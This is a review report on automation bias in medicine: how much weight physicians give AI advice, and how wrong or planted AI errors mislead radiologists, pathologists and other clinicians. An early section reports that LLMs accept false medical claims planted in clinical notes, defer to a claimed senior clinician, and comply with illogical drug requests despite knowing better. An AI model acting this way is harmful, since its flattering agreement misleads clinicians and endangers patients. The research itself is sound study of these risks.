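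Suppose that, given her summary, the model outputs "heart failure" in 95 percent of heart failure cases and 85 percent of clot cases. Its agreement is then only 1.12 times as likely if she is right as if the patient has a clot, and should raise her confidence from 70 to 72 percent. If she gives its agreement the same weight as the colleague's, she will be 90 percent sure on evidence that supports 72. Disagreement would be stronger evidence. If the model output "clot" despite her summary, her confidence in heart failure should fall to 44 percent.

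### Errors already in the notes

The physician may also paste another person's mistake into a prompt. A study in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026 tested whether 20 models would accept false medical information, using more than 3.4 million prompts. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, as *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation* describes. The researchers also collected health myths from social media and wrote fictional cases. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false information about 32 percent of the time overall, almost 47 percent when it appeared in discharge notes and 9 percent when it appeared in Reddit posts.

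Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted false advice in one note that patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus should drink cold milk. They accepted it even though the basic prompt had asked them to identify incorrect or fabricated information. A physician who asks only for a summary does not warn the model to look for errors.

The researchers conclude that the models respond more to how a claim is written than to whether it is true. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit is weak evidence for this, because the false claims were different. A popular myth may appear online next to many corrections, while a newly invented line in a discharge note does not. Prompts that kept the same claim but changed the question provide better evidence. Models accepted false claims more often when the user said they were a senior clinician and endorsed the claim.

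Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models accept false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45 percent of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25 percent. But *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that LLMs comply with illogical requests about drugs even when they have the knowledge to spot the flaw. Lopez and colleagues attribute this partly to training meant for consumer chatbots.

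### What reduces these effects

Several changes reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in the experiments by Lopez and Manoranjan and their colleagues.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that the clinician is unsure or inexperienced | Moderately harmful steps repeated in most runs (three models) | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Keeping only steps that appear in most of 20 runs | Potentially fatal steps repeated (21 configurations) | 32.1% | 5.3% |
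| More reasoning before the answer (GPT-5) | Loss of correct diagnoses after a flawed list | 10.4 points | 1.7 to 4.4 points |
| Medical fine-tuning (Gemma 3 27B) | Leading diagnosis changed after a patient insisted on a close alternative | 79.2% | 48.3% |

Some of these gains came with drawbacks. The filter that kept only frequent steps retained just 73 percent of the expert's helpful ones. More reasoning cut the rate at which GPT-5 accepted a correct argument from 86 to 26 percent. Telling the model about the clinician's uncertainty preserved the benefit of good input but did little about the most dangerous advice. The share of potentially fatal steps that appeared in at least one run fell only from 29.6 to 23.5 percent, and one version of the warning raised it for GPT-5.

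Warnings also help with planted errors. Medical Economics (2025) describes an earlier test in which six models repeated or elaborated on invented diseases, laboratory values or signs in up to 83 percent of cases. One of the researchers told HIT Consultant (2025) that a one-line caution in the prompt cut the errors "nearly in half".

There is less evidence on reducing the effect of a patient's identity. UCSF CODEX reports that prompting reduced bias in 67 percent of cases for GPT-4o in the audit by Omar and colleagues. Young and Matthews found that turning on reasoning changed the models' overall pain ratings and opioid choices more than it changed any difference between groups. The choice of model mattered most, with the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the same white male patients ranging from 6 percent in one model to 93 percent in another. A hospital that switched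 models could change treatment for everyone by far more than any racial difference the audit detected.

Lopez and colleagues recommend asking models that agree too easily for a diagnosis before revealing one's own. This would have prevented GPT-4o's 29.8-point loss, but in their experiment the model always received the full case. In the invented example, the physician had already left out the uneven swelling and the week in bed, so the model would still lack those details even if asked first. Pasting in the complete notes would supply them, along with any errors the notes contain.

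## How much weight physicians give to AI advice

A physician who reads AI advice can ignore it, adopt it or move part of the way toward it. Researchers measure how much weight the physician gave the advice by comparing two judgments of the same case, one made without the advice and one with it.

### Measuring the change

For judgments on a numerical scale, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

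weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20 percent of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells, and software then suggests 40 percent. If she settles on 30 percent, she has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, so she has given it a weight of 0.5. Staying at 20 percent gives a weight of 0, and adopting 40 percent gives a weight of 1.

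The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. It also gives a negative number if the pathologist moves away from the advice, for example −0.5 if she drops to 10 percent. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, avoid negative values by dividing the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. But their version ignores direction, so the pathologist who dropped to 10 percent would score 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way toward the advice.

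People typically move about 30 percent of the way toward someone else's advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. In a study they cite of general practitioners estimating cancer risk with AI help, the doctors moved an average of about 54 percent of the way toward the AI's estimate. Physicians can't move partway on a yes-or-no diagnosis, so researchers count how often they switch answers.

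### How far a physician should move

The best weight for the AI's advice depends on how accurate the physician and the system are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. If neither guesses too high or too low on average and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimizes the squared error of the final estimate is P² / (P² + S²), where P is the physician's typical error and S is the system's. This weight is one half when the two are equally accurate.

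When a physician and an AI look at the same image, their errors are often correlated. The table shows the best weight to give the AI's advice when the errors are uncorrelated and when their correlation is 0.5.

| Physician's typical error | System's typical error | Best weight, unrelated errors | Best weight, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 points | 15 points | 0.31 | 0.14 |
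| 15 points | 10 points | 0.69 | 0.86 |

When the physician and the system rely on the same evidence, whichever is less accurate adds little to the other and should get much less weight than if their evidence were different. Combining their estimates is therefore less useful. In the last row, the best combination has a typical error of 8.3 points when the errors are unrelated but 9.8 when they are correlated, only slightly better than the system's 10 points alone.

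### When advice helps overall

Physicians rarely know the typical error of a system, but a hospital can still work out whether the advice helps on balance. Let p be the share of cases in which the advice is right, G the accuracy physicians gain on those cases, and L the accuracy they lose on the rest. Advice raises overall accuracy if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (G + L). With a gain of 15 points and a loss of 30 points, the two sides are equal at p = 2/3. In 300 cases, 200 pieces of right advice would add 30 correct diagnoses and 100 pieces of wrong advice would remove 30. At p = 0.8, accuracy would rise by 6 points.

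Following advice more often does not by itself lower the accuracy a system needs to improve a physician's decisions. For example, a physician might be right in 80 percent of cases without help, whether or not the system is right. If she always defers, her accuracy rises by 20 percentage points when the advice is right and falls by 80 when it is wrong, so the system must be right more than 80 percent of the time to help her. If she follows half of the advice that contradicts her, she gains 10 points and loses 40, and the threshold is still 80 percent. It falls to two-thirds if she follows half of the right advice but only a quarter of the wrong advice. The threshold therefore depends on how well she distinguishes right advice from wrong, and her overall willingness to follow advice changes only how much she gains or loses when the system is above or below it.

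The condition treats every error as equally harmful. A hospital that considers a missed cancer worse than a needless biopsy would have to weight the gains and losses accordingly. Trials with planted errors, discussed later in this report, measure the loss directly.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that in 1,300 assessments of ear images, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing AI advice and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, a net gain of 26 percentage points. Wrong advice can explain at most 13 of those 46 changes. In the other 33, the software's diagnosis matched the clinician's correct first diagnosis, but the clinician still changed it. Some changes therefore come from looking at the image a second time, and a study that attributes them all to the advice will misjudge its effect.

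### Radiologists and shared evidence

The most detailed evidence on under-reliance comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's health system. They estimated the probability of each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. They saw some X-rays alone and others with the patient's clinical history, an AI prediction or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Many radiologists judged the same patient with and without AI, in one version of the experiment at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

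The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their own probability estimates moved 18 percent closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4 percent. This supports keeping radiologists involved, because they can use information that the AI lacks. An ideal combination of radiologists and AI would have been more accurate than an estimated 86 percent of the radiologists.

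To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and taking their logarithm makes it possible to add separate pieces of evidence together. An ideal reader would have b = d = 1 and count only what the AI adds to her own knowledge. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. The 0.26 can't be compared with the general practitioners' 0.54, because b and d apply to evidence rather than to distances between estimates.

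Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain why it sometimes made radiologists less accurate. A radiologist who made only this mistake would adjust in the right direction, but not far enough, and would still do at least as well as without advice. The best-fitting model included a further error, in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

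A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading can adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 10 percent of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40 percent, while the AI puts it at 30 percent. If both are responding to the same shadow and know nothing else, a sensible final estimate lies between 30 and 40 percent. But 30 percent is three times the usual rate, so if she forgets that she has already counted the shadow, she may take the prediction as new evidence of disease. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would raise her estimate to about 50 percent, moving away from the AI's figure.

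The real radiologists showed the same pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, they raised their own estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered the estimate. The researchers also sorted cases by how this mistake should affect the radiologist's judgment.

| Predicted effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of cases | Observed change in average error with AI |
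|---|---|---|
| Moves in the right direction, but no farther than she should | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves in the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

These changes almost cancel out when weighted by their share of cases, so the average effect was close to zero. Encouraging radiologists to trust the AI more would not be enough, because giving its advice more weight would also make the changes in the wrong direction larger.

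When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists lowered their probability estimates and became more accurate. This is evidence against another possible explanation for underweighting, that fear of liability makes radiologists reluctant to rule out a finding. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise beliefs after AI recommendations, also found underweighting.

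Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. For one common finding, shadowing in the lungs, the best policy assigned about half of cases to the AI alone, even when a missed diagnosis was weighted so heavily that radiologists' pay hardly mattered. Most of the remaining cases went to radiologists without AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the physician Eric Topol call radiology "stuck between distrust and dependence" and also argue for separate roles.

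This conclusion assumes that radiologists keep making these mistakes. If they learned to combine the evidence correctly, the best policy would be for them to use AI in many more cases. The experiment used an academic image classifier first described in 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to generative AI.

### Pathologists who moved almost halfway

Rosbach and colleagues found greater reliance among 28 pathology experts. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with AI predictions. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The predictions, including the errors, came from a working AI system. They were accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

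In the final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But some laboratory tests require at least 25 percent tumor cells, and the advice did not help experts judge whether samples met this cutoff. In 67 cases, experts switched to the AI's side of the cutoff, correcting an error in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

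Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7 percent, which is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 assisted estimates. The 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the risk of being misled when only the AI was wrong must have been higher than 7 percent.

However, no group repeated the task without AI. An expert whose first estimate was far too low would tend to give a higher one on a second look anyway, and this could be mistaken for movement toward the AI's advice. The true weight may therefore be below 0.44, and some of the 38 switches may have been unrelated to the advice.

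### Dermatologists who rarely switched

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports strong resistance to AI advice. The researchers asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, to classify 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice, and controlled whether the advice was correct.

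The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10 percent) in which they were wrong and the AI was right. They kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86 percent) in which they were right and the AI was wrong. They therefore gave up correct answers at a higher rate (14 percent) than they corrected wrong ones (10 percent), so they seem to have resisted nearly all contrary advice rather than picked out the bad advice.

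The dermatologists corrected 139 errors but made 82 new ones, a net gain of 57 correct answers among more than 5,300 judgments, so accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point. If they had always followed the AI, they would have gained 1,384 correct answers and lost 569, raising accuracy by about 15 points. The difference shows how much accuracy physicians can lose by relying too little on advice that is better than their own judgment. It does not show that dermatologists should defer to AI in practice, because the researchers had decided how often the advice was right.

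An earlier trial of 50 physicians suggests the same problem with LLMs. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to an LLM did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. Some of the shortfall may have come from how physicians asked the LLM questions rather than from rejecting its good answers.

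### Whether the source matters

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether physicians discount advice about chest X-rays when they think it comes from AI. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (October 2026) describes a randomized study that found no such penalty among internists on medical school faculties. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. Attitudes may have changed in the five years between the studies as physicians began to use LLMs, but the studies also differ in specialty and task. The radiologists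 judged advice in their own field, while the internists considered the kind of consultation they would normally request from a specialist.

Physicians who follow AI advice and specialist advice at the same rate give the AI too little weight if it is more accurate than the specialist, and too much if it is less accurate.

### Experience, confidence and workload

More experienced physicians tend to change their judgments less in response to AI advice. Küper and colleagues found this among dermatologists. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance fell by 0.06 on their 0-to-1 scale with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to over 15, but only two of their participants had less than five years' experience, so the estimate is weak evidence about beginners. In the ear study, professors accepted advice that contradicted them in 66 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for senior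 residents and 80 percent for junior residents.

After rejecting the software's recommendation, professors gave the correct diagnosis in only 11 of 26 cases. Senior residents did about as well (14 of 30), and junior residents did worse (8 of 48). Among the radiologists, neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit from advice. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the same experiment, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy. Physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can take advice in those cases.

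Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, though the evidence for this was borderline. Those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates had relied on it more. The AI's advice may have made them more confident, or they may have followed it when it looked plausible. A physician's confidence after seeing AI advice is therefore poor evidence that they checked the advice.

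*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians on 21 written cases each. The clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, yet accepted 50 percent of the wrong ones. They also rejected 16 percent of the right ones, so the group both over-relied and under-relied on the AI. They gave no diagnosis of their own first, so neither the trust ratings nor the acceptance rates show how many of the wrong recommendations changed a clinician's mind.

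Time pressure increased the weight pathologists gave to the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful switches were no more frequent with the countdown, with 19 in each condition. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. A ten-second countdown is also an imperfect substitute for a heavy workload, because a busy pathologist can still spend longer on a difficult sample.

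Reliance can also change over months of use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the flagged clots at first and 12 percent by the second year, though some rejected half while others accepted nearly all. The decline may have occurred because the radiologists learned when the software was reliable, or because they checked it less carefully. Researchers can't tell which from the hospital's records without the radiologists' judgments from before they saw the advice.

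## What physicians do when the advice is wrong

Many experiments on wrong advice compare it with right advice and leave out physicians' unaided judgment. The gap in accuracy then combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Suppose physicians diagnose 80 percent of cases correctly with right advice and 50 percent with wrong advice. If their unaided accuracy is 75 percent, wrong advice lowers it by 25 points. If it is 55 percent, wrong advice lowers it by only 5 points, and the other 25 points of the gap come from right advice.

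### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the BI-RADS scale. The radiologists believed that an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

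| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, resisted wrong AI suggestions better than the other groups. When the suggestion was wrong, they still rated only 45.5 percent of mammograms correctly. That figure is imprecise because the group had only five radiologists. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier experiments, also reports that experts followed wrong advice less often.

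Dratsch and colleagues compared each radiologist's ratings when the AI's suggestions were wrong with their ratings when the suggestions were right. No one read the mammograms unaided, so the 60-point drop in accuracy among the least experienced radiologists overstates the harm from wrong suggestions if right ones helped them at all. For example, if they would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30.

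Less experienced physicians may gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the gain.

### Errors from working software

The ten British breast-screening readers whose detection of certain cancers fell from 71 to 39 percent allow a more direct comparison, because they read the same 60 cases twice, first alone and then six weeks later with commercial software. The errors were real ones made by the software, which had missed those cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the same readers did better with the software on normal mammograms it had wrongly flagged. They correctly cleared a median of 39 percent of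 these with the software and 21 percent without it.

A false alarm can still contain useful information. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and on one normal mammogram it marked three, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read the mammogram without the software, but only two did after seeing the marks. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

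Both results could also have a different cause. All ten readers used the software in the second round, and if they had become less willing to recall women by then, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more normal mammograms even without it. Eye tracking gives some support for an effect of the software, because readers' gaze changed only when its output was wrong. On the cancers the software had missed, readers made about 6 percent fewer fixations per second. That change is small compared with a 32-point fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

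False alarms misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine readers examined 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the least experienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the most experienced. Some of the changed ratings may have risen only one step, which would not necessarily lead to treatment.

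*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* also examined the software's own errors, and compared clinicians' answers with their first diagnoses. When the software contradicted a correct first diagnosis, clinicians abandoned that diagnosis at least 28 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the dermatologists in the previous section.

### Trained physicians and planted LLM errors

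*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the recommendations for three vignettes contained serious planted errors, while the rest had access to unaltered recommendations. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

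Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent of cases with flawed advice.

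The 14-point loss is an average over all six vignettes. If physicians did equally well on the three vignettes without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. It would be even larger among physicians who consulted the model, because those who ignored it could not be misled.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, presents it as a measurement of automation bias. But the control group had error-free AI advice, so the trial does not compare AI with no AI. Flawed advice may have pulled physicians below their unaided level, or they may only have missed the help the control group received. If the model helped the physicians in Pakistan as little as it helped those in the trial by Goh and colleagues, whose scores were only 2 points higher with it, most of the 14-point difference would be harm from the flawed advice. But the physicians in Pakistan may have gained more from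 the model, because they had trained to use LLMs and had different cases.

The trial also doesn't show whether training helps because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group. It shows only that trained physicians can still be misled, and they might have done worse without the course.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a follow-up trial in which 72 trained physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six vignettes. Both groups saw the errors but only one received a warning, so the trial tests the effect of the warning and does not measure the harm caused by the errors.

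### Errors physicians would have made anyway

A physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have reached it without the AI's influence. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) accounted for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* by recording what the AI would have suggested to physicians who could not see its output.

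Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 voice consultations with patients simulated by an LLM, drawn from a pool of 40 difficult cases. A separate assistant, built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, listened to every conversation and suggested possible diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned each consultation to show or hide these suggestions. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

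Physicians listed up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 75 percent of consultations with the assistant and 65 percent without it. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and physicians put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of those (57 percent). In the 120 unassisted consultations, physicians never saw the assistant's suggestion. It was wrong in 47 of them, and physicians put the same wrong diagnosis first in 19 of those (40 percent).

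Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a researcher might have counted all 29 shared errors as over-reliance. At the unassisted error rate, the assisted physicians would have made about 21 of those errors anyway, so the assistant may have caused about 8. The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17.0 points, but it was not statistically significant (P = .09), and the confidence interval ran from a 2.7-point reduction to a 36.8-point increase. The trial is therefore compatible with both substantial over-reliance and none.

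Physicians and the assistant were likely to make the same mistakes because the assistant's only information came from the conversation. If a physician forgot to ask about a symptom, the assistant didn't have that information either.

The published totals also allow a rough estimate of how many right diagnoses were lost to wrong suggestions. Unassisted physicians put the right diagnosis first in 61 consultations, and the hidden suggestion was also right in 47 of these. The other 14 must have come from consultations in which the suggestion was wrong, and they make up 30 percent of those consultations. The same subtraction for assisted physicians leaves 6 right diagnoses in 51 consultations with a wrong suggestion, or 12 percent. When the suggestion was right, assisted physicians were correct in 82 percent of consultations and unassisted physicians in 64 percent. Wrong suggestions thus lowered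 accuracy by about as much as right ones raised it, but right suggestions were more common. This estimate assumes that every match with a right suggestion counted as a right diagnosis, and it does not adjust for differences between cases or physicians.

The assistant appeared to help most on the hardest cases and to reduce accuracy by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter. But cases counted as easy if unassisted physicians in the same trial had usually solved them. Some will have counted as easy because those physicians were lucky, and the assisted physicians would then look worse on them even if the assistant had no effect.

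An ultrasound experiment with a similar control had a clearer result. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, had 11 doctors in Thailand diagnose 150 images of the liver and bile ducts with and without software, four weeks apart. About half of the doctors started with the software. When the software's leading diagnosis was wrong, the odds that doctors gave the same wrong answer were 3.9 times as high if they could see that diagnosis (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 6.2). For example, an error that doctors would make in 10 percent of cases alone would occur in about 30 percent with the software. The software still made the doctors more accurate overall.

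### Whether a colleague would mislead them as much

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a human colleague misleads physicians in the same way. In their view, the experiments show how physicians handle advice in general. Alternatively, physicians may check a machine's advice less carefully than a colleague's, or defer to it more readily. Wrong AI advice would lower accuracy in either case, so a fall in accuracy is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

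Gaube and colleagues tested whether physicians use advice differently depending on its labeled source. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians eight chest X-rays each, with correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. They told some physicians that the advice came from AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists and non-radiologists alike were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated advice as worse when it carried the AI label but relied on it just as much.

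This favors the objection, although eight cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the label. It also shows that physicians' opinions of AI can be a poor predictor of whether they follow its advice.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that some physicians are consistently easy to mislead, but their study offers little evidence about who is susceptible because each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28 percent misdiagnosed both of these cases and another 28 percent diagnosed both correctly. Each share is only slightly higher than the quarter or so expected if every radiologist had the same 50 percent chance of getting each case right. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted susceptibility.

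Other experiments have found mixed effects of labeling advice as AI. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study with the same materials, physicians were more accurate when the advice carried the AI label. All of the advice was correct, so the study could not show whether the label would also make physicians more likely to follow wrong advice.

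*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports an experiment outside medicine in which 370 students screened job applicants' résumés, some of them without advice. Students scored 68 percent without advice, 73 percent with correct advice and 58 percent with wrong advice. Compared with no advice, correct advice raised scores by about 5 points and wrong advice lowered them by about 10. Average scores did not differ significantly between students with human advice, AI advice and no advice.

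A medical trial could separate the two accounts by randomly assigning the same cases to no advice, advice labeled as human or advice labeled as AI. The advice would be identical under both labels, including its errors. Physicians would also need to see the same track record for both sources, because someone who believes that the AI is right 95 percent of the time and the colleague 80 percent has good reason to follow the AI more, even without a bias toward machines. If physicians still accepted more wrong advice under the AI label, or spent less time checking it, that would be evidence of automation bias. If wrong advice reduced accuracy equally under both labels, that would support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's account.

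The trial should also include unmarked cancers, to test whether readers miss them as often when they believe a colleague placed the marks.

Even if the label itself makes no difference, AI advice could still do more harm in practice than a colleague's advice. Physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, as Gaube et al. note, while software can offer a diagnosis before they have formed a view. A colleague can also discuss doubts with them.

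### From planted errors to practice

The experiments contained far more wrong advice than a hospital would want from a system in use.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%) | Planted |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 (25%) | Planted |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed-advice group | 3 of 6 (50%) | Planted |
| AuntMinnie, breast-screening readers | 28 of 60 (47%) | Commercial software, in a test set rich in errors |
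| Cusacovich and colleagues, assisted consultations | 51 of 140 (36%) | The assistant itself, on difficult cases |

High error rates let researchers observe many errors with few participants, but they also make the average effect of the advice look worse. The drop in accuracy per wrong suggestion is easier to apply to practice, although it also depends on which cases the errors affect. Real software tends to fail on difficult cases, which physicians often get wrong too. In Madrid, unassisted physicians were right in only about 30 percent of the consultations in which the assistant was wrong, so there were few correct answers that its advice could change to wrong ones. The drop can be much larger when researchers plant errors in cases that most physicians would have solved alone.

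Wrong advice could do more or less harm in practice than in studies that use written vignettes. A physician with a real patient can order a test, ask a colleague or change the diagnosis at the next visit, and she has more reason to be careful because a mistake could hurt the patient. But she may also be interrupted or have a full waiting room, and nobody has told her that she is taking part in a study of AI advice.

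AI errors may be harder to catch when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare, as radiologists and airport baggage screeners do, typically miss more of the targets. An AI error in a reliable system is also a rare target. The paper adds that people who work under the same conditions tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion may not help much.

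*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related problem called automation complacency. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, or when they are near the end of a shift. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI to draft documents, fits this account. Clinicians reported checking about 70 percent of AI-drafted content on average. They checked less if they trusted the tools more, and they checked more if they had seen errors, which users of a reliable system seldom do. The survey cannot show whether they skipped the passages that most needed checking.

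There is also evidence that complacency does not cancel the benefit of a better system. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

The risk from each error can therefore rise while the total harm falls. Suppose a system is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and misleads physicians in half of them, causing 15 mistakes. A better system is wrong in 5 cases but misleads physicians in 80 percent of them, causing 4. Patients as a whole are safer with the better system, but physicians catch a smaller share of its errors. None of the experiments in the table varied the error rate while keeping the cases the same, so they cannot show whether the risk per error rises as systems improve, or how steeply.

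Physicians do not necessarily learn from experience that a system is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give an invented drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, 70 percent of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians learned the outcome of each decision immediately.

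The physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients in the "highly sensitive" group and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both. The patients differed only in their labels, so this comparison doesn't require a group without AI. The physicians' treatment choices may explain why they failed to notice the error. In the "highly sensitive" group, they treated about 27 of 30 patients and saw about 19 of them recover, but they left only about 3 untreated, too few to show how often patients recovered without the drug.

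## Whether AI advice widens or narrows gaps between patient groups

The experiments in the previous section averaged their results over all patients. A few others recorded or varied the patient's race, skin tone, religion or age, so the researchers could compare physicians' decisions for each group with and without advice. These experiments measure what the physician decides, while the LLM audits described earlier compare a model's answers for different patients.

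### One script, two patients

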